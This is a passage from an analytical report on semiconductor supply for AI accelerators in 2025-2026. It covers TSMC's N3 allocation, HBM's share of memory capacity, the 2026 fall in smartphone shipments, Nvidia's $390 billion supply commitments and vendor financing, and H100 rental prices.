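These measures seem to have helped more than talk of a fixed supply suggests. N3 accounted for 25 per cent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter, according to AllInvestView's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Earnings Recaps* (2026), and 33 per cent in the third, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion between those quarters. If wafers made up the same share of total revenue in both, N3 revenue grew by about 70 per cent in six months. This figure measures sales rather than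 wafers started, and higher prices may explain some of the growth, but TSMC probably could not have earned so much more without delivering more wafers.

Demand still exceeded supply. On the July call, an analyst said he and his colleagues assumed that customers wanted 30 to 50 per cent more wafers at 3 nanometres and below than TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei said only that the gap was "very big". But he did not take customers' requests at face value. He said he believed every one of them, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", and that TSMC was checking the progress of data centres to make sure its chips would not end up in storage.

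TSMC also chose not to ration wafers by price. Wei said customers could not survive a fourfold or fivefold price rise, and joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 per cent; TSMC's was 67.7 per cent. TSMC therefore had to choose who got the wafers, and Chiam and colleagues found that AI companies had clear priority over makers of consumer electronics. Accelerators bring in more money per chip and account for most of TSMC's growth. Phone makers had held similar priority on earlier nodes.

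### Phones at TSMC, from half of revenue to a fifth

Phones brought in 51 per cent of TSMC's revenue at the end of 2020. Their full-year share fell from 35 per cent in 2024 to 29 per cent in 2025, while high-performance computing's share rose from 51 to 58 per cent, according to TSMC (2026).

The quarterly figures below all originate in TSMC's results. BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q4 FY2021 Earnings Call* gives the shares for late 2021, and Counterpoint Research gives those for early 2022. Each dollar amount is the share multiplied by that quarter's revenue.

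| Quarter | Total revenue | Phones | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2021 | $15.7 billion | 44%, $6.9 billion | 37%, $5.8 billion |
| January to March 2022 | $17.6 billion | 40%, $7.0 billion | 41%, $7.2 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $33.1 billion | 30%, $9.9 billion | 57%, $18.9 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $35.9 billion | about 26%, $9.2 billion | 61%, $21.9 billion |
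| April to June 2026 | $40.2 billion | 22%, $8.8 billion | 66%, $26.5 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $46.7 billion | 21%, $9.8 billion | 68%, $31.8 billion |

Phone chips lost a large part of their share of TSMC's revenue because nearly all of the company's growth came from high-performance computing. TSMC still earned about as much from phone chips in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and over 40 per cent more than in late 2021.

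TSMC could have earned the same revenue from phone makers while selling them fewer wafers, because some had begun to buy N2, which costs more. The $31.8 billion also includes products such as PCs and game consoles, which TSMC counts as high-performance computing. But those older products cannot have grown by two-thirds in a year, so most of the increase must have come from AI data centres.

### How many accelerators a phone wafer makes

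Chiam and colleagues thought phones were the most likely source of extra wafers. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders assuming that phone sales would grow slightly in 2026, but by March sales looked set to fall. If the companies cut their orders, TSMC could use the capacity for accelerators. The table lists Chiam and colleagues' two cases and adds the number of chips per wafer that each implies.

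| Phone wafers moved to AI | Extra Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | Or extra TPU v7s | TPUs per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, or 21,850 | about 0.1 million | 4.6 | about 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25%, or 109,250 | about 0.7 million | 6.4 | about 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The two ratios for Rubin should be the same but differ because of rounding. At 6.4 GPUs per wafer, 21,850 wafers would make about 140,000 GPUs, which rounds to 0.1 million.

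Rounding can't explain why the ratio is so low. A Rubin GPU has two processor dies, each about as large as the B200's. About 65 of these dies fit on a wafer, enough for 32 GPUs if every die worked. If 60 per cent worked, as Epoch AI thinks most likely for the B200, a wafer would supply about 19 GPUs. If a fifth of the packages then failed, about 16 would remain, roughly two and a half times the number in the SemiAnalysis projection.

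Chiam and colleagues do not explain the gap. Defects alone could account for it only if about a quarter of the dies worked, a poor yield for a node in its fourth year of production. Chiam and colleagues may have included each GPU's share of the system's other N3 chips, such as Vera and the switches, and also assumed a lower yield. Without their calculations, estimates of how many more Rubins a quarter of the phone wafers could make range from 0.7 million to about 1.7 million.

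The effect on phone makers is easier to estimate. A wafer yields about 580 good phone processors once a node has matured, so 21,850 wafers would make nearly 13 million. By the SemiAnalysis ratio, each extra Rubin would take the wafer space of about 90 phone chips. All 437,000 wafers would make about 250 million phone processors, enough for roughly a quarter of the billion or so phones sold each year. Most phones run on chips from older nodes, so a shortage of N3 can't have affected their supply much.

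Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that by September TSMC had begun to move capacity between customers because large customers had changed their orders. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, got more N3 capacity. Supply-chain sources told Chen that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced production.

### Why HBM leaves less memory for everything else

A designer who gets more logic wafers also needs more HBM, which takes much more factory capacity than ordinary DRAM for the same storage. Each chip in a stack loses area to the vertical connections and the wide link to the processor, and a single bad layer can spoil the whole stack. Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much capacity as ordinary DRAM, rising towards four times with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses, and higher still with the next.

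They equate 27,690 million gigabits with about 7 per cent of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80 per cent of HBM demand, which implies that HBM is about 9 per cent of all DRAM measured in bits. HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM, so it uses an estimated 22 to 28 per cent of the industry's DRAM wafers.

Each accelerator also needs more HBM. Rubin carries 288 gigabytes, 50% more than the first Blackwell chips, and Chiam and colleagues expect its successor, Rubin Ultra, to carry about four times as much as Rubin. Amazon and Google are moving from 8-chip stacks to 12-chip stacks. Nvidia wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits a second per connection, which reduces the number of stacks that meet its requirements. In March, SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to that speed than Micron was.

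AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory. Each Vera processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor, Grace. Nvidia specifies LPDDR5X, a low-power type that expensive phones also use, although Chiam and colleagues call it DDR, the usual name for server DRAM. One Vera uses as much of this memory as 128 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

A full rack shows how the two kinds add up. It has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors.

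| Memory in one rack | Amount | Ordinary DRAM that the same factory capacity could make | Phones with 12 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on the GPUs | 20,736 GB | 82,944 GB, at four to one | 6,912 |
| LPDDR5X on the Veras | 55,296 GB | 55,296 GB | 4,608 |
| Total | 76,032 GB | 138,240 GB | 11,520 |

So each GPU in the rack takes up as much memory capacity as 160 phones and as much logic wafer space as perhaps 90. The memory figure is firmer because it rests on published specifications and one ratio. However, many phones have less than 12 gigabytes, so the same memory capacity would supply more of them.

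Memory makers had reason to favour HBM while it earned them more than ordinary DRAM. In 2026, prices of ordinary DRAM rose so fast that its profit margins caught up with, and perhaps overtook, those on HBM, which customers had bought under fixed-price contracts. A maker with a free production line could now do as well by selling memory for servers or phones. Chiam and colleagues expected accelerator companies to have to offer more money for HBM in negotiations for 2027. If makers then shifted factory space to HBM, ordinary DRAM would become even scarcer.

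A fall in phone and PC sales would free some factory space for HBM, but less than it first appears. If shipments of consumer devices dropped by a quarter, memory makers would have 27,690 million gigabits to spare. Chiam and colleagues note that this equals nearly 80 per cent of the year's HBM demand, but the freed memory is ordinary DRAM. The factory space used to make it would produce only a quarter to a third as much HBM, or 20 to 27 per cent of the year's demand.

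Even that would be plenty for the 0.7 million extra Rubins in the wafer example, which would need 202 million gigabytes of HBM, about 5 per cent of the year's demand. A 10 per cent drop in consumer shipments would free enough factory space to make it. But memory for servers needs the same space. Cloud companies were replacing old servers as well as adding AI ones, and Chiam and colleagues expected this demand to outweigh the weakness in phones and PCs for two years. They also thought memory makers had already allowed for a 10 to 15 per cent fall in consumer shipments, so only a deeper fall would leave them any space to reassign.

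### The fall in phone sales

Phone shipments, at least, fell further than that. Companies shipped 255.3 million smartphones in the third quarter of 2026, 22 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to *Smartphone Shipments Decline 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC, which calls this the steepest fall in any quarter to date. Its rival Counterpoint Research estimated a fall of 20 per cent, to the lowest level in 14 years, and also linked it to the supply of memory (Singh, *Global Smartphone Shipments Hit a New Low with 20% YoY Decline*, 2026).

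IT-Online (2026) reproduces IDC's figures for each company.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025, millions | Third quarter of 2026, millions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 61.4 | 57.8 | −5.8% |
| Apple | 59.7 | 57.3 | −4.0% |
| Xiaomi | 43.4 | 30.7 | −29.2% |
| OPPO | 39.1 | 25.6 | −34.5% |
| vivo | 27.9 | 19.1 | −31.5% |
| Others | 96.0 | 64.8 | −32.5% |
| Total | 327.3 | 255.3 | −22.0% |

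Apple and Samsung made 37 per cent of the phones in 2025 but accounted for only 8 per cent of the fall in shipments. The other companies together shipped 66 million fewer phones.

According to IDC, memory costs rose by about 350 per cent in a year, to about four and a half times their earlier level. A rise like that does the most harm to cheap phones. Suppose, using invented figures, that memory once made up $20 of the price of a $150 phone and $50 of the price of a $1,000 phone. Those amounts would now be $90 and $225. If the makers passed on the whole increase, the price of the cheap phone would rise by 47 per cent and that of the expensive one by less than 18 per cent. TSMC had already said in January that demand for high-end phones was less sensitive to memory prices, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

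The pattern also explains how TSMC's phone revenue could hold steady while phone shipments collapsed. TSMC sells its most advanced wafers for expensive phones, whose sales barely fell. The cheap phones that disappeared used older chips, so their loss would have freed few N3 wafers for accelerators.

IDC blames an "AI-led memory crisis", and AI probably did cause most of the fall. At the start of the year, phone companies were ordering chips in expectation of slight growth, but the outlook worsened as memory prices rose. HBM alone was using about a quarter of DRAM wafers, not counting the ordinary memory in AI servers. No comparable source of new demand appeared in the same months.

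Several other causes contributed, though. Cloud companies were replacing old servers, which would have raised demand for DRAM even without the AI boom. Memory makers had cut investment after the 2022 glut, so they had fewer cleanrooms to expand into. IDC mentions high prices for other components, and Wei told analysts in July that economic uncertainty, as well as component prices, was hurting consumer demand. A weak economy would also hit buyers of cheap phones hardest, so the pattern in the table cannot separate the two causes. None of these sources estimates how many phones would have sold without the AI boom, so attributing an exact share of the 22 per cent to it would be a guess.

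IDC expects no recovery before 2028. It also noted that some phone companies had raised production plans despite poor sales because they feared components would be harder to get in 2027. If demand stays weak, they will be left with unsold phones. Their early purchases also make the memory shortage harder to gauge, since some of the demand comes from companies preparing for a worse shortage.

### What limited accelerators in 2026

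Well-placed observers disagreed about which input was holding back accelerators.

| Source | Date | Inputs named as limits | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiam and colleagues | March | N3 wafers, then memory | Too few cleanrooms for either; packaging easing |
| TrendForce | April | N3 wafers and packaging, along with substrates and materials | Larger chips use more of everything |
| TSMC | July | Packaging, with wafers also very short | Customers cannot package all the chips they want |
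| Chen | September | N3, N2 and CoWoS | All three still in short supply |

In December Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, added optical components and printed circuit boards to the list, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026). A shortage of either can hold up a system even when its chips are ready.

Sources disagree most sharply about packaging. Chiam and colleagues wrote that CoWoS was tight but easing, and that TSMC had no reason to build more CoWoS capacity than its N3 wafers could fill. Designers could also turn to ASE, Amkor or Intel. Four months later, Wei said packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth". TrendForce expected the severe shortage to begin easing only slightly by 2027.

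Each view could have been right when it was expressed. If TSMC sizes its packaging lines to match its wafer output, the two limits are always close together, and a fairly small change can reverse which is lower. N3 output seems to have grown quickly between March and July, and packaging may have fallen behind.

Wei said that rival packagers would help TSMC sell more wafers, but he also said that TSMC had far too few wafers to meet demand. If every advanced wafer already has a buyer, more packaging elsewhere cannot raise wafer sales immediately. The extra packaging could still help AI customers take wafers from phone and PC makers, or help TSMC fill the fabs it was building. Wei was also answering questions about whether Intel's packaging threatened his business, which gave him a reason to sound relaxed.

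The component that limited supply also depended on the company. TrendForce reports that Nvidia noticed the tightening early and secured wafers, CoWoS capacity, HBM, circuit boards, substrates and T-glass, a glass cloth that keeps substrates from warping. Google also had strong demand but was slower to secure some components, which held back its growth. Nvidia could therefore have been waiting for wafers in the same month that Google was waiting for substrates. Multi-year contracts widened these differences by tying up supplies that a latecomer might otherwise have bought.

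Wafers are the most likely main limit in early 2026. Chiam and colleagues and TSMC both pointed to them, and a lack of cleanrooms is the slowest of these problems to fix. From July, the case for packaging is about as strong. The role of memory is less clear. HBM was scarce throughout, but customers had fixed most of their purchases in advance, so a shortage would mainly have hurt those who wanted more than they had booked.

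Cheaper parts were also scarce, much as they had been in 2021. Wei said in July that power-management chips were short because AI data centres need so many of them, even though the chips are made on processes as old as 90 and 180 nanometres. TSMC was also short of machines for testing finished chips and had to spend more on them. EconoTimes expects the pressure on wafers and packaging to last through 2027 and 2028.

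## How chip designers and cloud companies secured supply, 2025 to 2026

By 2026, companies could rarely get extra wafers, packaging or memory at short notice, so accelerator designers reserved supplies years ahead. Nvidia's binding orders for parts and factory capacity more than tripled between April and October, to $390 billion. Google and Amazon made more of their own accelerators, and AI companies signed up to use them. Some buyers could not pay for so much hardware themselves, so Nvidia used its own credit to help them.

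### What a supply commitment promises

The strictest supply commitments, called take-or-pay, require the buyer to pay for the goods whether or not it takes them. Some buyers also pay part of the price early, which helps the supplier build the factory. Micron said in June 2026 that Nvidia and other customers had committed $22 billion to secure its memory, according to CNA's *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*.

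In a hypothetical deal, a customer promises to buy $1 billion of memory a year for five years and pays a deposit of $500 million, which will come off its last bill. After two years the market price of memory halves. If the customer keeps its promise, it pays $1.5 billion more over the remaining three years than it would on the open market. If it breaks its promise, the memory maker sells the same chips to others for $1.5 billion less but keeps the deposit, for a net loss of $1 billion.

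Memory makers have tried long contracts before, but one company's memory was much like another's, so customers switched suppliers or demanded lower prices whenever the market weakened. Ben Barringer of the investment firm Quilter Cheviot told CNA that customers might abandon the new contracts too once memory stopped being scarce. The deposits are the best reason to expect customers to keep these contracts, because recovering money that a supplier has already spent on a factory is harder than disputing a future bill. In September, Micron said it had contracts for more than 75 per cent of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

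### Nvidia's $390 billion

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion during the second quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. That financial year runs from late January 2026 to late January 2027. The commitments reached $390 billion at the end of the third quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. They had been less than $5 billion at their low point after the 2022 glut.

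Nvidia attributed both increases mainly to memory. Even if only half of the $160 billion it added between April and July was for memory, that half was more than twice the value of all the HBM sold in 2025, although Nvidia also buys ordinary memory. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said in August that demand would allow growth of much more than 70 per cent in financial 2028, but Nvidia could be confident of enough supply for only 70 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Memory Stocks Surge Overnight After Nvidia More Than Doubles Purchases*.

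| Financial year in which payment falls due | Commitments on 26 July 2026 | Commitments on 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Most of the purchases that Nvidia added between July and October were for financial 2028, which begins early in 2027. The $203 billion is about what Nvidia would need for that whole year. Its forecasts imply revenue of roughly $424 billion in financial 2027 and, with growth of 75 per cent, $740 billion in financial 2028. At the gross margin of 72 to 73 per cent that it expects, goods sold for $740 billion would cost about $204 billion to make. The comparison is approximate because Nvidia buys parts months before it sells the finished product, but it suggests that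 Nvidia has ordered enough for sales to grow by about 75 per cent.

After the 2022 glut, Nvidia wrote off $1.13 billion on unwanted orders, about 12 per cent of its commitments in July 2022. The same share of $390 billion would be about $48 billion. Nvidia could absorb such a loss, because its net income was $65.3 billion in the October quarter alone.

Huang reportedly told senior executives in August that he was concerned about how much memory and how many wafers Nvidia had promised to buy while large cloud companies were looking for alternatives to its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* attributes this account to *The Wall Street Journal*. Huang left in November, and Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

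A commitment secures a quantity but not necessarily a low price. Nvidia has been honouring prices it had agreed with customers while its own costs rose, and it expects its gross margin to drop from 74.8 per cent to 71 or 72 per cent in the quarter ending in January 2027. It plans to set new prices for its 2028 financial year, which will pass some of the cost of scarce parts on to customers.

### Agreements on substrates, packaging, testing and optics

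In October and November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with companies that make or handle the lesser-known parts of an accelerator. The details below come from The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds Samsung Electro-Mechanics to substrate supply chain* (2026) and TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*.

| Supplier | Agreement | Expected result |
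|---|---|---|
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Ibiden and Unimicron | Substrates | With the three companies' help, 2.5 times as much substrate capacity for Nvidia within three years |
| Kinsus | Substrates | More than 3.5 times its present capacity for Nvidia by the third quarter of 2028 |
| Amkor | Packaging in Arizona and South Korea | In South Korea, over four times the interposer capacity by the end of 2028 |
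| SPIL | Packaging in Taiwan, from interposers to testing | More capacity reserved for Nvidia by mid-2029 |
| King Yuan Electronics | Chip testing | More capacity in 2027 and 2028 |

The October deals also covered optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light for fibre-optic cables, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026).

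Nvidia is paying for part of this construction. Its agreements with Amkor are worth nearly $3 billion. They include a $1.5 billion prepayment for Arizona, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in July in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*. Nvidia is also giving SPIL several billion dollars. Kress told analysts that Nvidia might help other suppliers in the same way.

### What was left for rivals

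Nvidia has probably secured cheaper memory than its rivals because of its size. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027, and AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google $3.70 to $4.10. At those prices, the memory for an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would cost Nvidia $6,900 to $7,600 and a rival $8,500 to $9,400. Tom's Hardware reports that SemiAnalysis also believes Nvidia informally gives SK Hynix's parent group early access to its GPUs in return for the lower prices.

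The Information reported in January 2026 that TSMC had turned down requests for more chips from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which wanted to make more TPUs for Google. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC's C.C. Wei had told investors it could meet only about a third of the demand for its most advanced chips. Buyers tend to ask for more than they need during a shortage, so the true gap was probably smaller.

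TSMC's largest customers still secured the most supply. According to a DIGITIMES report summarised by Maruccia in *TSMC's 3nm capacity is now reserved for its biggest customers only*, most N3 capacity was going to Apple and Nvidia and a smaller share to AMD and Intel, while Broadcom had trouble increasing production.

On 4 December 2026, TSMC held a ceremony in Phoenix to begin building its fifth Arizona fab. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked for more wafers in her speech. TSMC's C.C. Wei replied that there were none left and asked what would happen to everyone else if one customer got them all, as Yam News's *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能* (2026) reports.

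AMD, too, announced plans in May to spend more than $10 billion on its supply chain in Taiwan, and Su later said it would spend more than that. AMD now plans three to five years ahead with its suppliers, up from one or two, according to Money Morning's *The Chip Shortage Just Got a 2027 Date Stamp*. Google's delay in securing some components, which TrendForce reported in April, shows the disadvantage of starting late.

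### Whether early contracts add capacity

Nvidia describes its contracts as a way to expand production, but they may mostly reserve a fixed supply for whoever can pay first.

The substrate and packaging deals support Nvidia's description. Kinsus and SPIL are adding production lines that they might not have risked without a promised customer, and Nvidia's prepayments cover part of the cost. Long contracts also encourage other suppliers to expand. Broadcom told reporters that customers were signing three- or four-year agreements, and Jacobs explains in *Broadcom sounds the alarm* that these give suppliers a clearer view of demand before they invest in new lines.

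But most of Nvidia's commitments come due before suppliers finish adding capacity. About $272 billion of the $390 billion, or 70 per cent, is payable by January 2028. Kinsus will not reach its target until later that year, SPIL will take until 2029, and Micron expects memory to stay in short supply until at least 2027. Most of what Nvidia will receive in the next year must therefore come from factories that already exist or that suppliers had already started building. Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for example, will supply Nvidia from its existing plants first.

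The contracts mainly redistribute supply through 2027 and are likely to add to it from 2028. Nvidia's rivals may not benefit much from the added supply at first, because several suppliers are reserving their new production lines for Nvidia. Money also does less to secure wafers than memory or substrates, as TSMC's refusal of Nvidia's request shows.

### Custom accelerators and Nvidia's margin

At a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia would charge $40,000 for an accelerator that costs $10,000 to make. If a cloud company designs an equally good chip and pays a partner such as Broadcom $20,000 for each finished one, it saves $20,000 per chip, so a $1 billion design project pays for itself after 50,000 chips. If its chip does only half as much work as Nvidia's, the company needs two to replace each Nvidia chip and saves nothing.

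Only a very large buyer can use enough chips to justify the cost of designing its own and the risk that the design is poor. Amazon, for example, received nearly 1.1 million of its Trainium2 chips in 2025. Google does not publish how many TPUs it makes, but in October 2025 it agreed to supply up to a million to Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude.

The largest agreements with AI companies cover several kinds of chip. DIGITIMES is the source for the Cerebras deal, TechRepublic's *OpenAI Taps Nvidia in $100B Compute Pac* for the Nvidia deal, and the companies' announcements for the others.

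| AI company | Chips | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon's Trainium2 | October 2025 | Over 1 million by the end of 2025 |
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | October 2025 | Up to 1 million |
| OpenAI | Its own design, with Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 |
| OpenAI | AMD's GPUs | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts |
| OpenAI | Cerebras's processors | April 2026 | Reportedly over $20 billion |
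| OpenAI | Nvidia's GPUs | September 2025 | At least 10 gigawatts, under a letter of intent |

Huang estimated that 10 gigawatts would power 4 to 5 million GPUs. These plans may overlap or change, so adding them up would overstate what OpenAI will use.

Most custom accelerators, including the TPU and Trainium, need the same scarce inputs as Nvidia's GPUs, so designing a new chip doesn't increase the supply of wafers. SemiAnalysis's projection implies that a wafer yields about 14 of Google's newest TPUs. At that rate, a million of them would take around 73,000 N3 wafers, or 7 per cent of the N3 output estimated for 2026.

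Having its own chip may help a cloud company get a larger share of TSMC's capacity. If TSMC avoids giving all its capacity to one customer, a cloud company that also buys Nvidia's GPUs benefits from two allocations, Nvidia's and the one for its own chip. According to Yam News, Broadcom has become one of TSMC's three largest customers within three years, mostly by designing AI chips for Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

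A few designs avoid some of the shortages. Cerebras makes one processor from an entire wafer and puts the memory on it, so it needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, though TSMC still makes the wafer. Nvidia sells the Groq LP30, a Samsung-made chip that also keeps its memory on the processor. That memory is fast but small. I-Connect007 puts the total in a full rack at 128 gigabytes, less than half of what a single Rubin GPU carries, so Nvidia uses the LP30 for only one stage of answering a user and Rubin GPUs for the rest.

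Companies that make custom chips still buy Nvidia's. Amazon will install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between August 2026 and July 2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). That is about a million a year, close to the number of Trainium2 chips Amazon received in 2025. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with custom chips, Kress did not answer directly.

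### Why suppliers did not build faster

TSMC plans its factory use around customers' yearly forecasts, but AI companies' plans have changed too quickly for this to work well. Maruccia points out that if AI demand fell, customers might be unable to pay for what they had ordered, and TSMC would have idle production lines.

Only $26 billion, or 7 per cent, of Nvidia's commitments falls due after January 2029. Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build, so the one TSMC has just begun in Arizona should start production between late 2028 and late 2029. TSMC will need customers for it well into the 2030s, and no contract that Nvidia has disclosed guarantees them. Nvidia will probably sign more contracts by then, but TSMC takes the risk of paying for the fab first.

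TSMC has announced $265 billion of investment in the United States, enough for 12 factories, according to Yam News headlines. It was also speeding up work in Arizona to begin production there on N3, its 3-nanometre process, in 2027. In Japan, The Information's sources expected TSMC to convert a plant under construction to make 2-nanometre chips, but the company later planned to make N3 chips instead.

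Customers who could not get enough supply from TSMC began looking for other suppliers. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that by July 2026 the shortage was pushing work to other foundries, packaging and testing companies, and factories outside Taiwan. Samsung was trying to win AMD as a customer. Nvidia had agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel. In January 2026 Maruccia thought Intel was well placed to take the orders TSMC could not fill, but a few months later he wrote that it was still struggling to raise output or find customers.

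Neither Samsung nor Intel has yet weakened TSMC's position. TSMC's share of the world foundry market rose from 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 75 per cent in the third. Changing foundry takes years, so orders that either company won in 2026 would not yet show in these figures.

### How buyers paid

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft increased their combined capital spending from $219 billion in 2024 to about $360 billion in 2025, counting Microsoft's fiscal year to June. Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. These companies can pay for much of this with profits from their other businesses, and they can borrow cheaply.

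Neoclouds such as CoreWeave borrow against their accelerators and their customers' contracts, and Nvidia says that many AI clouds and AI developers are growing faster than their finances can support. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia's solution is to promise to pay for a minimum part of a data centre's capacity, which reassures the banks. In return, Nvidia takes a share of the rental income above that minimum.

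The hypothetical cloud company that bought $100 million of GPUs with a loan owes $25 million a year, spends $8 million on running costs and normally earns $45 million. Nvidia now guarantees it an income of $33 million, just enough to cover the loan payments and running costs, and takes a quarter of anything above that.

| | Normal year | After rents halve |
|---|---|---|
| Rental income | $45 million | $22.5 million |
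| Nvidia's share or payment | Receives $3 million | Pays $10.5 million |
| Left after running costs | $34 million | $25 million |
| Left after the loan payment | $9 million | Nothing |

The company survives the slump and its lenders get their money. If rents stayed low for all four years of the loan, Nvidia would pay $42 million, but it would have made a gross profit of about $75 million on the GPUs. The deal would have been worthwhile for Nvidia if it could not have sold the GPUs to anyone else.

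In 2026 Nvidia usually could have, so it must support neoclouds partly for future benefits. The analyst Daniel Newman argues that neoclouds are valuable to Nvidia because they will not design competing chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia had $36 billion of these revenue-sharing agreements in July and $32 billion in October. Kress said Nvidia would remain selective about new support.

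Nvidia also guarantees other companies' leases. Its maximum exposure reached $118 billion in November, of which $105 billion is for one campus in Ohio. SB Energy is building the site, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years and fill it almost entirely with Nvidia's hardware. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia has to cover the rent, up to that limit. The guarantees take effect in stages, beginning in fiscal 2029, and shrink as OpenAI pays. Nvidia estimates that each generation of chips installed there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue.

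Kress had questioned how Nvidia chose which companies to support, and she reportedly halved its original commitment to the Ohio project. The $530 billion in the Tom's Hardware headline combines Nvidia's guarantees with its purchase orders, leases and other promises as they stood in the summer. The guarantees alone came to $108.5 billion at that time.

### The argument over circular finance

Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales, but in effect it has traded chips that cost about $2.5 billion to make for a stake in its customer. The stake is worth having if the customer earns good money from the chips. Otherwise, the order didn't reflect lasting demand, and suppliers may already have built factories to fill the order.

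Tunguz (2026), a venture capital investor, noted in August that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers had grown by 13 per cent in a quarter and its other data-centre sales by 25 per cent, and argued that Nvidia was financing the buyers behind the faster growth. Nvidia held about $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds that bought its chips. It had also let some large customers pay later. Its average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, which amounted to about $16 billion of extra credit.

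Nvidia rents back some of the chips it sells. By November 2025 it had agreed to spend $26 billion over six years on servers from cloud companies, according to Liberal.gr's *H Nvidia διπλασίασε τις προβλέψεις για επενδύσεις στο cloud*, which cites The Information. Nvidia uses most of the rented capacity for its own research. In a deal similar to Nvidia's investments, AMD offered OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares as OpenAI installs AMD's GPUs.

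Kress replied that independent investors judge every deal for themselves and that Nvidia's risk is limited. She expects AI developers to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, and says other customers could use the hardware if a developer changed its plans.

The scale of the financing mostly supports her view for 2026. The $32 billion of revenue-sharing agreements covers several years, while Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the October quarter alone. More than half of those sales went to hyperscalers, whose purchases grew 23 per cent that quarter, compared with 18 per cent for other buyers, reversing the pattern Tunguz had noticed. Chips were so scarce that losing the buyers Nvidia supports would at first have shortened the queue without leaving factories idle.

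Her point about other customers is weaker. Other buyers could take OpenAI's chips if only OpenAI ran into trouble, but hyperscalers, neoclouds and AI developers all depend on people and businesses paying for AI. If that income fell short, they would all want fewer chips at once. Nvidia cites the cloud companies' backlog of more than $2 trillion, but some of it comes from AI developers that need to raise more money before they can pay. In 2025 OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of services from Microsoft and reportedly $300 billion from Oracle.

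David Cahn's 2024 method roughly estimates the revenue AI would have to generate by doubling Nvidia's data-centre sales twice. Those sales are now running at $430 billion a year, which gives about $1.7 trillion a year. The method ignores the savings and extra sales that companies make by using AI themselves, and investors may accept lower margins while the market grows. Even so, the yearly figure is not far below the cloud industry's entire backlog, which customers will pay over several years.

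If demand fell in 2027, Nvidia would bear much of the cost, because it has promised to buy about a full year's worth of parts. Its present contracts cover very little after January 2029, so if demand fell then, most of the losses would go to TSMC, the memory makers and others with new factories to fill. Nvidia's lease guarantees in Ohio would be taking effect around the same time.

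## Who can get compute at the end of 2026, and at what price

Companies that have not reserved chips in advance can still rent accelerators by the hour, month or year, and rental prices show how scarce compute is for them. The price of renting an H100 fell sharply between 2023 and late 2025, then rose again in 2026. By November, some customers were paying twice their original rate to keep renting H100s, a model that was then four years old.

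### The price of an H100 since 2023

H100s rented for about $4.70 an hour at first and soon for more than $8, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*, a 2024 essay by Eugene Cheah. One-year contracts were far cheaper, mostly $2.65 to $3.30 an hour in the second half of 2023, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the source of the figures below.

| Period | Composite index | Typical one-year contract |
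|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65 to $3.30 |
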